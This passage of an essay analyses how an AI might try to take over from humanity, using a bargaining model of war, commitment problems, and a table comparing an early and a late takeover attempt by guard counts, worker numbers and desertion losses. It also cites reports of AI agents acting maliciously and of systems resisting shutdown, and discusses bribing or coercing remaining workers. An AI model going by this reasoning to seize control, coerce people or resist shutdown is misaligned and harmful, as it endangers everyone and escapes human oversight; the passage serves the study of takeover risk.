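The reasoning comes from a standard model of war. Suppose people and an AI both want resources worth 100. In a war, the AI would have a 60 percent chance of winning everything, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the AI and 40 − 10 = 30 to people. Any peaceful split that gives the AI between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

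The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses the same model but thinks war is fairly likely. One reason is that the two sides may disagree about who would win, since AI abilities are hard to measure. If the AI thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, it will want at least 70 percent of what is at stake. If people think their chance is 60 percent, they will want at least 50 percent. These demands add up to 120 percent, so no division can satisfy both sides.

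His other main reason is that AI keeps getting stronger. Suppose that in a year the AI's chance of winning will be 90 percent. It could then reopen the deal and demand at least 80, leaving people with no more than 20, when they could get 30 by fighting now. Unless the AI can bind itself to today's terms, people who foresee this have a reason to attack first, and the AI has a reason to expect an attack. Goldstein therefore proposes limits on how fast AI can improve. He also suggests letting AIs take part in democratic politics, so that they have something to lose.

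Human enemies often limit their wars by sparing each other's cities and prisoners. Goldstein doubts that humans and an AI could limit a war this way, because the AI might have no cities or prisoners for humans to spare.

An AI's dependence on workers makes the commitment problem worse. While the AI needs tens of millions of people, they can punish a broken promise by stopping work, much as Sharp advised subjects to do. They might ask to keep control of the power stations as a guarantee. But that guarantee would lose its value as the AI built its own power stations and became strong enough to ignore the deal. The remaining reason for the AI to keep the deal would then be Barnett's argument from law and precedent, which would be strongest if there were many AIs that needed protection from one another.

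Keeping people alive might also take a significant share of an AI's resources on Earth. Greenblatt's tiny estimate of the resources needed to spare humanity is a share of everything an AI might eventually reach in space. On Earth, eight billion people living as densely as in Bangladesh would take up about 6 million square kilometres, or 4 percent of the land, which an AI in a hurry might be unwilling to give up.

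### An early and a late attempt compared

Suppose one AI tries to take over while it still needs 20 million workers, and another waits until it needs only 10,000. Each worker depends on three other people, counting relatives and those who supply food and medical care. Each AI guards its workers and the people they depend on at the old American planning figure of 20 guards per 1,000 people.

| | Early attempt | Late attempt |
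|---|---|---|
| Workers who keep the AI running | 20 million | 10,000 |
| People who support them | 60 million | 30,000 |
| Guards for both groups | 1.6 million, mostly human | 800, possibly all machines |
| Help in defeating armies | Human governments and their troops | Little or none, if armies are already automated |
| Workers lost if 1 percent desert | 200,000 | 100 |
| Other people to control, contain or tolerate | 7.9 billion | Nearly 8 billion |

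The early AI has nearly all the problems of a human conqueror. Its 1.6 million guards are people who could desert, and its workers are spread over many countries. Controlling the other 7.9 billion people at the same ratio of guards to people would take another 158 million guards. The AI could succeed only if most governments surrendered and kept order for it, as Japan's did in 1945.

The late AI could pay 10,000 people extravagantly, or threaten them individually. But each of them might matter more. If they do jobs that no machine has learned, losing the wrong 100 could stop a chip factory. Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure how replaceable the last human workers are, and an AI that guessed wrong would find out only after it had attacked. The AI would also have to deal with nearly everyone else on Earth, although by then it might have the machines to do so.

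An attempt to take control at the end of 2026 would be early. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. That judgement dates from early in the year, and AI has advanced quickly since. Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. Robots have advanced less, and still need people to repair them and often to operate them.

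Nobody has properly counted how many people an AI would still need. Cotra would like researchers to work out the number across the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres, and track it each year. She thinks the difference between a million and a thousand matters a great deal, because a thousand people are few enough for an AI to bribe or coerce.
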